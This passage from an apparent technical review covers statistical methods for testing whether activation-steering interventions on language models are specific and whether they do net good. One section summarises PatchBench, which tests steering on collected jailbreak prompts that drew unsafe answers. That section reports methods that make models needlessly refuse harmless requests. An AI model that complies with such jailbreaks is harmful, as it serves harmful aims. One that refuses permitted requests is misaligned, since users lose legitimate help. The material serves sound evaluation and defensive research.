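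| Random direction of equal effect on unrelated text | Layer and amount of disturbance | Would anything that disturbs the model this much do as much? |
| Direction within the main activation subspace | The above, and the lines along which activations vary most | Would any push along the model's busiest directions do as much? |
| Direction rebuilt with randomly flipped labels | Layer, disturbance, examples and recipe | Does the recipe need the right labels? |
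| Reversed direction | Everything but the sign | Does it matter which way the vector points? |
| Wrong layer | The direction but not the place | Does it matter where the vector goes in? |

### Random directions of equal length

The simplest control is a vector whose numbers are each drawn from a normal distribution, then rescaled to the steering vector's length. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With d numbers per vector, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for 4,096 numbers. Random directions are therefore almost perpendicular to the steering vector, and a steering vector that outperforms them has only been shown to work better than unrelated directions.

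The real vector sometimes has a much larger effect than comparison vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured a normalised effect of 0.824 for the real vector and between −0.316 and 0.085 for four comparison vectors. The paper found that this specificity depended on the model.

Steering along a random direction can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's activations hold information about story events it has not yet written. They had four models write 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled those that changed relationships between characters as social. They then trained a probe to predict whether the next event would be social, and steered new stories from the open model OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's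 direction. For each of 100 random seeds, they compared an unsteered story with three others: one with the direction added, one with it subtracted, and one with a single random direction of equal length. The table shows the change in the social share of events, in percentage points.

| Strength | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
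| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random direction made the stories less social, so about a quarter of the reduction from subtracting the probe's direction could have come from disturbance alone. Measured against the random direction, adding the probe's direction has a larger effect than before (+23.7 and +33.9 points) and subtracting it has a smaller effect (−17.8 and −24.9). The probe's direction clearly matters in both comparisons, but one random direction isn't enough to tell whether most random directions would make stories less social or whether this one was unusual.

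The team's pilot with another model, Gemma-4-31B, shows a different weakness. At strengths 16 and 32, both adding and subtracting the probe's direction ruined all 30 stories. The ruined stories contained no recognisable events and scored zero, so the social share fell by about 24 to 26 points either way. A random direction of the same length ruined none. Comparing the two would have made the probe's direction look highly specific when it had only done more damage.

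### Why equal length is not an equal dose

A model's output is more sensitive to some activation directions than to others. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that from layer 3 onward, moving along the difference between two real activations affected the output more than moving along random directions. Steering vectors are averages of such differences. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that directions that subtract part of the original activation change the output more than directions that do not, so even two plausible baselines can differ in how strongly they affect the model.

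SAE features also need different steering strengths to have similar effects. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed a Llama model off topic with unrelated features and counted how often it stopped and started again. When they set each feature's strength separately, so that the average first attempt scored 30 out of 100, the model restarted in 7.4% of responses. When they used one strength for all features, the rate never rose above 2.7%, because the same strength reduced some responses to gibberish and barely affected others.

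A better match uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p gives the unsteered model's probabilities for the next token and q the steered model's,

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If only two tokens are possible and steering changes their probabilities from 73% and 27% to 50% each, the divergence is 0.11.

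In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) matched all the directions they tested, real and control, on average divergence over 16 tokens, using neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. For each direction, they searched for the strength c that brought this average to between 0.09 and 0.11. They did not look at any behaviour scores during the search, so it could not favour the real vector.

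For small interventions, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where v is the direction and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how quickly the output probabilities change as the activations move. If vᵀFv is four times as large for the steering vector as for a random one, then at equal strength the steering vector causes four times the divergence. To match it, the random vector needs twice the strength.

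With the divergence fixed at κ, the change in a behaviour score s is about

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction that raises the score fastest. The directions now differ only in how much of their disturbance goes into the behaviour, which is what a test of specificity should compare. The match holds only for the neutral prompts and the number of tokens used, and another set of prompts could give different strengths.

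A control for ablation needs to match the size of the change that the ablation makes. Removing a unit direction u from an activation h changes it by |h·u|, so ablating two directions of equal length can have very different effects on h. For an SAE feature, a random feature is a fair control only if it is about as active as the ablated one, since clamping an inactive feature at zero does nothing.

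### SteerCheck's three families of controls

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. Steering with the vector widened the gap between the model's scores for the wanted and unwanted answers by an average of 4.23 across 128 questions.

They compared this with three families of 320 controls, all at the same KL divergence. The first contained random directions. The second contained random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. This avoids a problem with ordinary random vectors, which lie mostly along directions that the model hardly uses. For the third, they rebuilt the steering vector from the same pairs of examples but chose at random which member of each pair counted as the wanted one.

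| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Controls reaching 4.23 | Holm-adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Label-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25% |

The team had preregistered a 1% significance level. The steering vector beat the random and main-subspace directions at that level. Its advantage over the label-flipped directions narrowly missed the 1% threshold but would have passed at the usual 5% level. Random directions widened the gap by 1.12 on average, so simply disturbing the activations at this strength produced about a quarter of the vector's effect.

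The preregistered test also had a second part, meant to detect harm to the worst-affected questions. It compared the seventh-lowest of the steering vector's 128 individual effects with the same figure for the controls. The vector failed this part against all three families of controls. Luo and colleagues had not established how often this part would detect a real advantage, so they conclude only that the vector's effect was not shown to be specific, not that it is nonspecific.

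### Why label-flipped directions can resemble the original

Much of the third family's strength comes from directions that resemble the steering vector, as the last two columns of the table show. A quarter of the label-flipped directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the steering vector. The four that matched its effect were near-copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

If the pairs of examples all differ in much the same way, randomly flipping their labels can give a control vector close to the original vector or its reverse. Flipping a pair's labels reverses its difference but leaves it on the same line, so adding up the differences with random signs gives a short vector close to that line. Matching the dose then scales this vector up to the original's strength. If every pair differed along exactly the same line, every control would be either the original vector or its reverse.

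Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the standard deviation of the cosines:

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the steering vector. A was 0.61 for this vector, close to the measured 0.58. Collecting more pairs does not solve the problem, because the part along u and the total length shrink at the same rate. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, layer and Qwen model, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

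The overlap does not invalidate the p-value of 0.016, whose validity depends on exchangeability, the assumption that if the labels meant nothing, each pair would be equally likely to have its labels in either order. But the overlap does limit what a reader can conclude from the failed test. Four near-copies of the steering vector matched it, which is no evidence that an unrelated direction could.

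Beating random directions is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls and sorted them by alignment with the steering vector. Controls with a cosine near 0.3 produced 73% of the steering vector's effect, and those near 0.5 produced 85%. This supports the claim that the general direction matters, but not that the named vector is the only one that would work. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines beside the p-value. Researchers can compute both from activations they already have, without further model runs.

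### Checking that the test can be passed

Failing such a strict test would mean little if no vector could pass it, so Luo and colleagues ran positive controls, with 512 test items and 999 controls in each family. Steering ought to be good at making a model continue English text in French, and a vector for this passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

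These results show that a real effect can pass. They calibrate the earlier test imperfectly because the team flipped labels in a balanced way this time, with eight pairs each way in every block of 16. All three passes failed a further check that allowed for a slight departure from exchangeability.

Two other papers used label-scrambled controls and got different results. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models on seven behaviours and froze 109 settings before testing them on new questions. Steering raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the controls' average effects were all near zero. The steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 105 of the 109 settings when the controls were random directions of equal length, in 92 when they were random directions of equal KL divergence, and in 79 when they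 were label-flipped directions.

In Llama 3.1, the steering vector beat the label-flipped controls in only 17 of 32 settings. Counts like this are more informative than the controls' near-zero average effects. Flipping labels at random is equally likely to produce a vector or its reverse, so the effects tend to cancel in the average even when each one is large.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a case in which a control using scrambled labels exposed a problem that a control using random directions did not. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a wrong option, and then explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh erased the direction that encoded the expert's option and measured how much the probabilities for the explanation's first token changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, this had more effect than erasing random directions drawn to match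 the activations' usual variation. But erasing directions built the same way as the original, from scrambled option labels, produced 61% to 76% of its effect.

Eftekharizadeh also checked how much each erasure removed. Erasing the scrambled directions removed about as much as erasing the real one, so that comparison was fair, but erasing the random directions removed about 1.9 times as much. In a smaller Llama model, the real direction passed the study's test when Eftekharizadeh replaced part of the activation instead of erasing it. But that edit was about three times as large as the edits using scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those using random ones, so its size could explain the pass.

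### Reversing the vector or moving it

Subtracting a direction that carries a behaviour should have the opposite effect to adding it. In the SteerCheck experiment, adding the vector changed the score gap by +4.23 and subtracting it changed the gap by −3.90. General damage would have moved the gap the same way both times, as it did in Jung and colleagues' pilot with Gemma.

Reversing the vector cannot lower the success rate much on a set of collected failures. If an unchanged rerun solves 6% of them, the rate can fall by at most 6 points. It is more useful to test whether the reversed vector repairs more failures than a rerun does. If it repairs as many as the original vector, the repair probably has little to do with the direction's meaning.

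Moving the vector to another layer tests a claim about where the model handles the problem. A distant layer makes a clearer test than a neighbouring one, which will often give similar results because a vector added at one layer is still present in the residual stream at the next. Researchers also need to match the dose again, because the typical size of the activations changes with depth. In a study of tool choice, *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) reports a net gain of 55 correct decisions for the real intervention, 14 for a random or reversed vector and 3 at the wrong layer.

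None of these controls can show that the vector's label is right. In the examples used to build the SteerCheck vector, every wanted answer began with "No" and every unwanted one with "Yes", so the vector could partly be pushing the model to disagree. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 science facts, presenting each one once from a user who had it wrong and once from a user who had it right. They scored two models in two ways, which gave four comparisons for each kind of user. Steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. They conclude that those three results fit general opposition to the user better than factual correction.

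In the remaining case, Qwen's score improved when the user was wrong, but its accuracy on those questions fell from 79.7% to 78.1%. A repair study should therefore evaluate its controls on the outcome it reports, which is whether the answer is correct.

### How many controls to run

The p-value formula from the test on randomised networks, known as a Monte Carlo p-value, also works for B controls:

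p = (1 + number of controls at least as good as the real direction) / (B + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain the added 1 in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the real direction is no different from the B controls, it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), and no result can justify a smaller p-value. Leaving out the 1 gives a p-value of zero whenever no control does as well as the real direction. It also raises the false positive rate, which with 20 controls and a 5% cutoff becomes 2/21, or 9.5%.

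For label-flipped controls, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if all the relabellings are distinct and none is equivalent to the original. With 50 pairs there are 2⁵⁰ ways to flip the labels, so repeats are not a practical concern.

The formula sets a floor under the p-value, and Holm's correction for k families of controls multiplies that floor by k.

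| Controls per family | Families | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 20 | 1 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 59 | 1 | 1/60 = 0.017 |
| 100 | 3 | 3/101 = 0.030 |
| 320 | 3 | 3/321 = 0.009 |

Li and Li ran 59 random directions, none of which matched the real one, so their p-value of 0.017 is the lowest they could have obtained. Luo and colleagues first ran 100 controls per family, then realised that no result could reach their 1% level and raised the number to 320. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used only five random directions per setting. Five controls cannot give a significant p-value, but they are enough for a rough comparison, and the paper's average effects hardly changed from one random draw to another.

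Jung and colleagues met the same limit in another part of their work. They ran one family of 1,300 tests with 10,000 random resamples each, so no p-value could be lower than about 0.0001. For any result to be significant, Holm's method required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004. No test in that family could have reached significance, so the team did not treat the lack of significance as evidence of no effect.

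The number of controls limits how small the p-value can be, and this limit matters most after a large search. For a search over 1,000 features, a researcher needs at least 19,999 controls to reach the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.05/1,000. Adding controls makes the p-value more precise but doesn't make up for having few failures to test on.

### Giving the controls the same tuning

A control is fair only if it had as many chances to succeed as the intervention being tested. The inert vector seemed to repair 48% of the failures at the best of 25 settings, so it would beat a random direction tried at only one setting by about 10 percentage points.

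One solution is to repeat the whole search for every control and compare the best result of each. With 59 random directions, 25 settings and 50 failures, that takes 73,750 runs. Another solution, which needs far fewer runs, is to choose the setting on tuning cases, freeze it, and run every direction once on each held-out case, as Raj did. With 50 held-out failures, the 59 controls then need 2,950 runs.

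Freezing the layer and strength removes the winner's curse but still gives the real direction a slight advantage, because the researchers chose both to suit it. A random direction might do better at another layer or strength, so the result supports a claim about the frozen setting only. Matching the KL divergence separately for each control removes part of this advantage by giving each direction its own strength.

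The same principle applies to SAE features. The right comparison for the best of 1,000 features is the best of 1,000 random directions on the same cases. Alternatively, researchers can test the best feature on new cases against random directions they have not selected for their results.

### Comparing with a plain prompt

A steering vector can pass all these controls and still do no better than a sentence in the prompt. If a vector makes a model check its units, researchers should also try a prompt that asks the model to check its units. Budget Forcing, which added the word "wait" in Fang and colleagues' study, comes close to such a comparison. Researchers should tune the prompt as carefully as the vector, trying several wordings on the tuning cases and settling on the best one before the test.

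Recent results do not consistently favour either prompting or steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports combined scores on Gemma-2-9B of 3.10 for prompting, 2.56 for the best of three steering methods, and 0.81 for the unmodified model. Steering could match prompting only for the most broadly defined behaviours.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations. The method compared well with prompting on AxBench, a steering benchmark, and on adopting personas, but prompting was better at complex instructions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting was strongest on AxBench, while the paper's steering method did best on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

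Most of these tests measure whether a method can make a model show a behaviour, not whether it can correct a mistake, so they cannot predict which method would repair more failures. A repair study needs its own prompting condition, run on the same failures with the same number of tries. If prompting repairs more failures, the direction may still play a causal role in the model's errors, but there is little practical reason to steer with it.

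## Counting what the intervention breaks

Researchers can compare an intervention with reruns, random directions and prompts on the failures alone. But a set of failures contains no correct answers, so it cannot show how many correct answers the intervention would turn wrong. Anyone who claims to have fixed a model is claiming that it now gets more questions right overall, which depends on both:

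change in accuracy = f·r − (1 − f)·b

Here f is the share of questions the model failed in the original run, and r is the net gain on those failures. The break rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong with the intervention on. b is the break rate minus the share of those answers that become wrong on an unchanged rerun.

In the running example, the model failed 230 of 1,000 questions. Suppose a vector repairs 23 more of these than a rerun does (10% of the 230). If it also breaks 23 more of the 770 correct answers than a rerun does (about 3%), accuracy stays at 77%.

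The more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of its correct answers an intervention has to break to offset the failures it fixes, because there are more correct answers to break and fewer failures to fix.

| Accuracy before | Failures per 1,000 | Value of b that cancels a 10-point repair gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10% |
| 77% | 230 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.1% |

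Correct answers need to be rerun without the vector for comparison, just as failures do. In the example, an unchanged rerun turns 88 failures right and 88 correct answers wrong. With the vector on, each count would be 111. A researcher who subtracted 88 from the repairs but not from the breaks would report a net loss of 88 questions that the vector didn't cause.

Running the intervention on all 1,000 questions, as *Legible Failures* did with its test trials, also gives a fair estimate of the overall change, but it doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. If running every question takes too much compute, researchers can test the failures and a random sample of the correct answers, then combine the two rates with the formula.

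### Five possible outcomes

Li and Li counted both repairs and breaks in their study of tool choice. Their main benchmark, When2Call, tests whether an AI agent chooses to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline.

A small classifier, the router, checks the model's activations for signs of a particular kind of error, such as calling a tool when the agent should have declined. When the router flags an error, the software reruns the input and adds a vector meant to correct it. The model chooses the highest-scoring of four responses, with no random sampling, so rerunning it without the vector would not change any decision.

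In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the router fired on 293 test decisions, of which 200 were wrong and 93 were right.

| Before the intervention | After the intervention | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The same wrong action | 47 |
| Wrong | The right action | 107 |
| Wrong | A different wrong action | 46 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

The net gain is 107 − 52 = 55 decisions, which raises accuracy on the 548 test decisions from 48% to 58%. But a study of only the 200 errors would have reported a 54% repair rate and missed that the intervention broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

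The break rate depends heavily on the denominator. The intervention broke 19.7% of the model's 264 correct decisions, which is the b in the formula and the rate that matters for overall accuracy. It broke 55.9% of the 93 correct decisions on which the router fired, which is the rate that matters for deciding whether to trust the intervention when it acts. If a router rarely fires on correct decisions, the break rate over all of them can be tiny even when the vector breaks most of those it is applied to.

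The net gain is also a poor guide to how many decisions an intervention will break. Li and Li ran the whole procedure with five random seeds, choosing the settings again for three of them. The net gain stayed between 53 and 67 decisions, while the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52.

### Leaving an error without reaching the right answer

Of the 153 wrong decisions that changed in Phi-3.5-mini, 107 (70%) became right and 46 changed to a different wrong decision. Those 46 do not affect accuracy, so the net gain does not include them.

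Li and Li illustrate this with an agent that can search for flights. The intervention makes the agent ask the user for more information instead of searching. If the user never gave a departure city, this fixes the error. If the user wanted something the tool can't do, the agent should have declined, so one error replaces another. If the request was already complete, the intervention breaks a correct decision.

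When a task has only two possible answers, any change to a wrong answer corrects it. With more options, a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one, so two interventions with similar net gains can differ in what happens to the errors. In Qwen3-8B, steering changed 38 errors to the right action and 14 to another wrong one. Adjusting the final scores of the four responses, without changing the activations, corrected 37 errors and changed 21 to another wrong action. The difference was not statistically significant, and Li and Li do not claim that either method is better.

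Which action the model switches to matters in practice because some errors do more harm than others. An unnecessary question wastes a user's time, but a search with an invented departure city may return the wrong flights. The new action is also evidence about why the intervention works. If a vector is supposed to encode the correction for a specific error, most of the decisions it changes should switch to the right action. A vector that only pushed the model away from its first choice, with equal chances for the other three actions, would reach the right one a third of the time.

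### Results that Li and Li declined to certify

Li and Li wrote down ten conditions before their final tests on three models. The intervention had to beat 59 random directions, correct more than half of the errors it changed, and break at most 5% of all correct decisions. For the last two of these, both the estimate and the unfavourable end of its 95% confidence interval had to pass.

| Model | Errors moved to the right action | Errors moved to another wrong action | Correct decisions broken, of those touched | Net gain | Result |
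|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 14 | 0 of 6 | 38 | Certified |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 27 | 1 of 50 | 36 | Declined |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 10 | 1 of 11 | 16 | Declined |

The two Qwen models have almost the same net gain. But in Qwen3-4B only 58% of the changed errors reached the right action, with an interval from 46% to 70%, so the true share could be below half. Gemma's result failed for the same reason. Li and Li say that declining a result means the evidence was insufficient, not that the intervention doesn't work.

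They also stopped earlier with some models. In Mistral-7B, the intended direction had a net gain of 12 decisions while random directions averaged 29, so there was no evidence that the direction itself was responsible for the gain. When they rechecked nine results from the whole project, all nine passed a rule that required only a positive net gain, but only one met the full set of conditions.

Even the certified result does not establish that the router rarely breaks the correct decisions it touches. The 5% limit on the break rate applied to all 211 correct decisions, and the router touched only six of them, too few to rule out a break rate of almost 40% among touched decisions. Li and Li acknowledge that none of the three models would have passed if the limit had applied only to touched decisions.

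### Harmful requests and their harmless neighbours

In safety work, a repair usually makes a model refuse a request that it previously answered. A vector that made the model refuse every request would therefore have a perfect repair rate. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes such a vector from a selective repair.

They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model help with something it should refuse. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models, using greedy decoding. A classifier identified 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model then compared these answers in pairs to rank them by harmfulness. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept the 50 most serious, 400 in all.

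For each failure, another language model wrote 19 prompts with the same harmful aim, including paraphrases, translations and versions with altered punctuation or spelling. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five that keep the structure of the original request but ask for something innocent, and five that reuse its most alarming words in an innocent question. After a good repair, the repaired model refuses the original and its 19 variants but still answers the ten harmless prompts.

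Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four of the models. AST adds a refusal vector to every prompt. CAST adds the same vector only when the activations resemble those for harmful prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt, and AlphaSteer learns an intervention designed to shrink to zero on harmless prompts. The table gives averages over the four models and the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam often used to measure general ability.

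| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | Change in MMLU score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |

AST would score best if the comparison included only harmful prompts, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless ones. The Gemma model refused all but 28.4% of them.

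Much of the damage from CAST didn't show up in MMLU scores. The Llama model's MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 26.3 points. In Gemma, the MMLU score fell by 0.52 points and the refusal rate rose by 22.0 points. This is probably because exam questions look nothing like harmful requests, so CAST rarely acts on them. An intervention is most likely to break correct cases that resemble the failures, so a repair study should deliberately include them.

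#### What the choice of failures does to the estimate

The unsteered models had answered every one of the original harmful prompts, yet they refused between 18% and 40% of the full harmful set, depending on the model. The researchers had selected prompts whose exact wording drew a harmful answer under greedy decoding. A reworded prompt can draw a refusal even without steering, as can a rerun with sampling. AST's 90.2% is therefore an apparent repair rate, and its net gain is 59.8 points.

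Each model's 50 failures were the most severe of about 800 candidates on average, and a method may work better or worse on milder ones. Selecting the most severe failures also makes regression to the mean likely, so new answers to reworded prompts would tend to be less harmful even without steering. Canesse and colleagues avoid this problem by counting refusals and testing the unsteered model on the same prompts.

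The accuracy formula treats every error as equally bad, which is rarely right for safety. Suppose 1 in 100 requests resembling those in PatchBench is harmful. Among 10,000 such requests, AlphaSteer would refuse about 49 more harmful ones and about 860 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Most ordinary requests look nothing like these, so the method should cause far fewer needless refusals in everyday use.

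### When more steering mostly adds errors

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering towards correctness improves reasoning. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers step by step to reach a target, going back when an attempt fails. The model solved 71% of the problems.

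By the end of an attempt, probes on the model's activations could rank a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one about 94% of the time. The researchers then built directions for correctness in several ways and used them to steer attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between tokens. They chose the settings on validation problems and compared steered and unsteered answers to the same 256 test problems.

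| Direction | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 5 | 4 |
| Vector trained to make correct answers likelier | 5 | 3 |
| Probe direction, applied at all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

At 71% accuracy, the model initially gets about 74 of the 256 problems wrong. Testing the first direction on those problems alone would have shown a repair rate of about 7%, although the net gain across all 256 was one correct answer.

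Nwadike and colleagues also varied how often they steered, using 512 problems. They steered once before the first arithmetic step, before every step, or at further points as well. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. A disturbance unrelated to correctness could have the same effect if the model is usually right, because most of the answers it could change are correct.

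The result comes from one very small model and one game, so it doesn't rule out useful directions in larger models. The paper cites studies that raised accuracy by steering behaviors such as reflection.

### Side effects beyond the repaired task

An intervention can change how a model writes or which requests it refuses without lowering its maths score. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of 23 methods meant to make two Gemma models express a chosen concept. They checked fluency, relevance to the question, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, resistance to jailbreaks, needless refusals, social bias and truthfulness.

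Side effects generally grew as the steering became more effective. When the team averaged eleven measures with equal weight, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. Some weak interventions slightly improved other abilities, so a side effect isn't always harmful. With most methods, relevance and fluency fell more on prompts in languages other than English, which an English-only test would miss.

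Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour affects others in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), using 67 behaviours and three models. They found a significant effect in 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points.

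These side effects are hard to guess from the vectors. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. Ong and colleagues' method uses only unsteered runs to estimate how a vector's effect travels through later layers. It correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. The method could help researchers decide which behaviours to test, but it could not replace the tests.

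General ability scores can also miss changes in safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that knowledge scores mostly held steady while steering made jailbreaks more successful. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering against made-up facts barely changed MMLU scores but lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 points. Researchers would need to test harmless requests too before calling that drop an improvement. Raj found that settings chosen to protect a set of benchmarks could still reduce abilities outside it.

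### Steering only when something looks wrong

A gate can turn the intervention on only when the model seems to be making the error, instead of steering every answer. *GAPS* (2026) explains that this leaves ordinary text untouched and reduces unnecessary loss of ability. *Legible Failures* used a gated method, and its gain shows that this can work.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give an exact formula for gated correction. In the notation used here, it becomes

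change in accuracy = f·d·r − (1 − f)·a·b

where d is the share of failures the gate catches and a is the share of correct answers it flags by mistake. The repair and break rates, r and b, now apply only to flagged cases. If the model makes no errors, f is zero and the gate can only do harm.

Their gate checks chemical claims against databases and, when a check fails, gives the model the right value instead of changing its activations. For molecular formulas, it caught 82% of the errors and repaired 97% of those it caught, and the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Finding errors was usually harder than repairing them. On another task, models that criticised their own answers without tools fixed 35 answers and broke 55.

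In the running example, suppose a gate catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers. If r is still 10% and b is still 3%, accuracy rises by 1.6 points instead of staying level. But a gate tends to flag correct answers that look like failures, and these may be easier to break. If b were 24% for the flagged correct answers, the gain would disappear.

When Li and Li raised their router's threshold so that it fired only at high confidence, it still broke more than half of the correct decisions it touched in Phi-3.5-mini. The router was still useful there, since removing it in a repeat of that experiment turned a net gain of 62 into a net loss of 32. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the net gain was 79 with the router and 94 without it.

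AST and CAST allow a similar comparison because they use the same vector at the same strength, and only CAST has a gate. On average over the four models, the gate reduced the loss on harmless prompts from 46.9 points to 18.1, but also reduced the net gain on harmful prompts from 59.8 to 42.1. In a fifth, much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, the gate lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 62.5% to 44.6% and made almost no difference on harmless ones.

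In an experiment with 300 medical questions, Liu found that constant steering corrected 39 answers and damaged 63. Gating the steering, so that it applied only when a probe signalled low confidence, brought the net change close to zero but produced no reliable gain. One version of the gate still steered at 93% of tokens, because the probe was trained on the last token of each text and was inaccurate on earlier ones.

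Any gate reduces damage somewhat because it steers less often. To test whether a gate picks the right moments, researchers can compare it with one that steers equally often but at random. *VERS* (2026) made this comparison while steering a reasoning model to cut needless self-doubt and save tokens. Its gate paused steering at 27.8% of possible points, and the random gate paused it at 28.2%. Accuracy was 86.75% with the VERS gate and 87.75% with the random one, which also saved more tokens.

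Researchers can also compare the gate with weaker steering that does the same amount of damage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) made this comparison for steering that makes models decline to answer when they are unsure. It also required the gate to keep at least 80% of the benefit on uncertain errors while causing at most half as many needless refusals as ungated steering on questions the model had answered correctly. In Gemma, the gate failed at every threshold. But ungated steering had caused needless refusals on only about five of the 644 questions Gemma had answered correctly, so the measured reduction in damage depended on one or two questions.

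## How many cases and reruns are needed

A result based on one or two questions could easily reverse in a second test. The margin of error in a repair study depends on how many separate failures the researchers collected and how many times they ran each one.

### What counts as one case

Four runs of one question are not four independent cases, because a vector that happens to suit that question will tend to help in all four. Rewordings of a question form a cluster for the same reason. In Fang and colleagues' collection, a problem the model missed all eight times counted as eight cases.

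In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for shared problems almost doubled the standard error on MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into several languages. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that makes such corrections.

### When more reruns stop helping

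For n cases with m runs of each in both arms, the mean net gain has

variance = B/n + W/(n·m)

and the standard error is its square root. B, the between-case variance, measures how much the true gain differs from case to case. W, the within-case variance, measures the luck in one pair of runs. For right-or-wrong answers,

W = average of [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]

where p₀ and p₁ are a case's chances of success without and with the intervention.

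In the running example, p(1 − p) averages 0.136 over the 230 failures. If the vector changes p little, W is about 0.27, and one run per arm gives a standard error of √(0.27/230), or 3.4 percentage points, from sampling alone. A measured gain of 5 points then has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 12 points, so the researchers cannot distinguish it from zero.

Using four runs per arm halves the error from run-to-run randomness, but it does not reduce B, the variance in the true effect across cases. Suppose a vector raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 on 64 of the 100 coin-flip failures, lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on the other 36, and has no effect on the remaining 130 failures. The average gain is then about 5 percentage points, B is 0.067, and W, the run-to-run variance, is 0.20.

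| Runs per arm | Standard error from sampling alone, points | Standard error for the uneven vector, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
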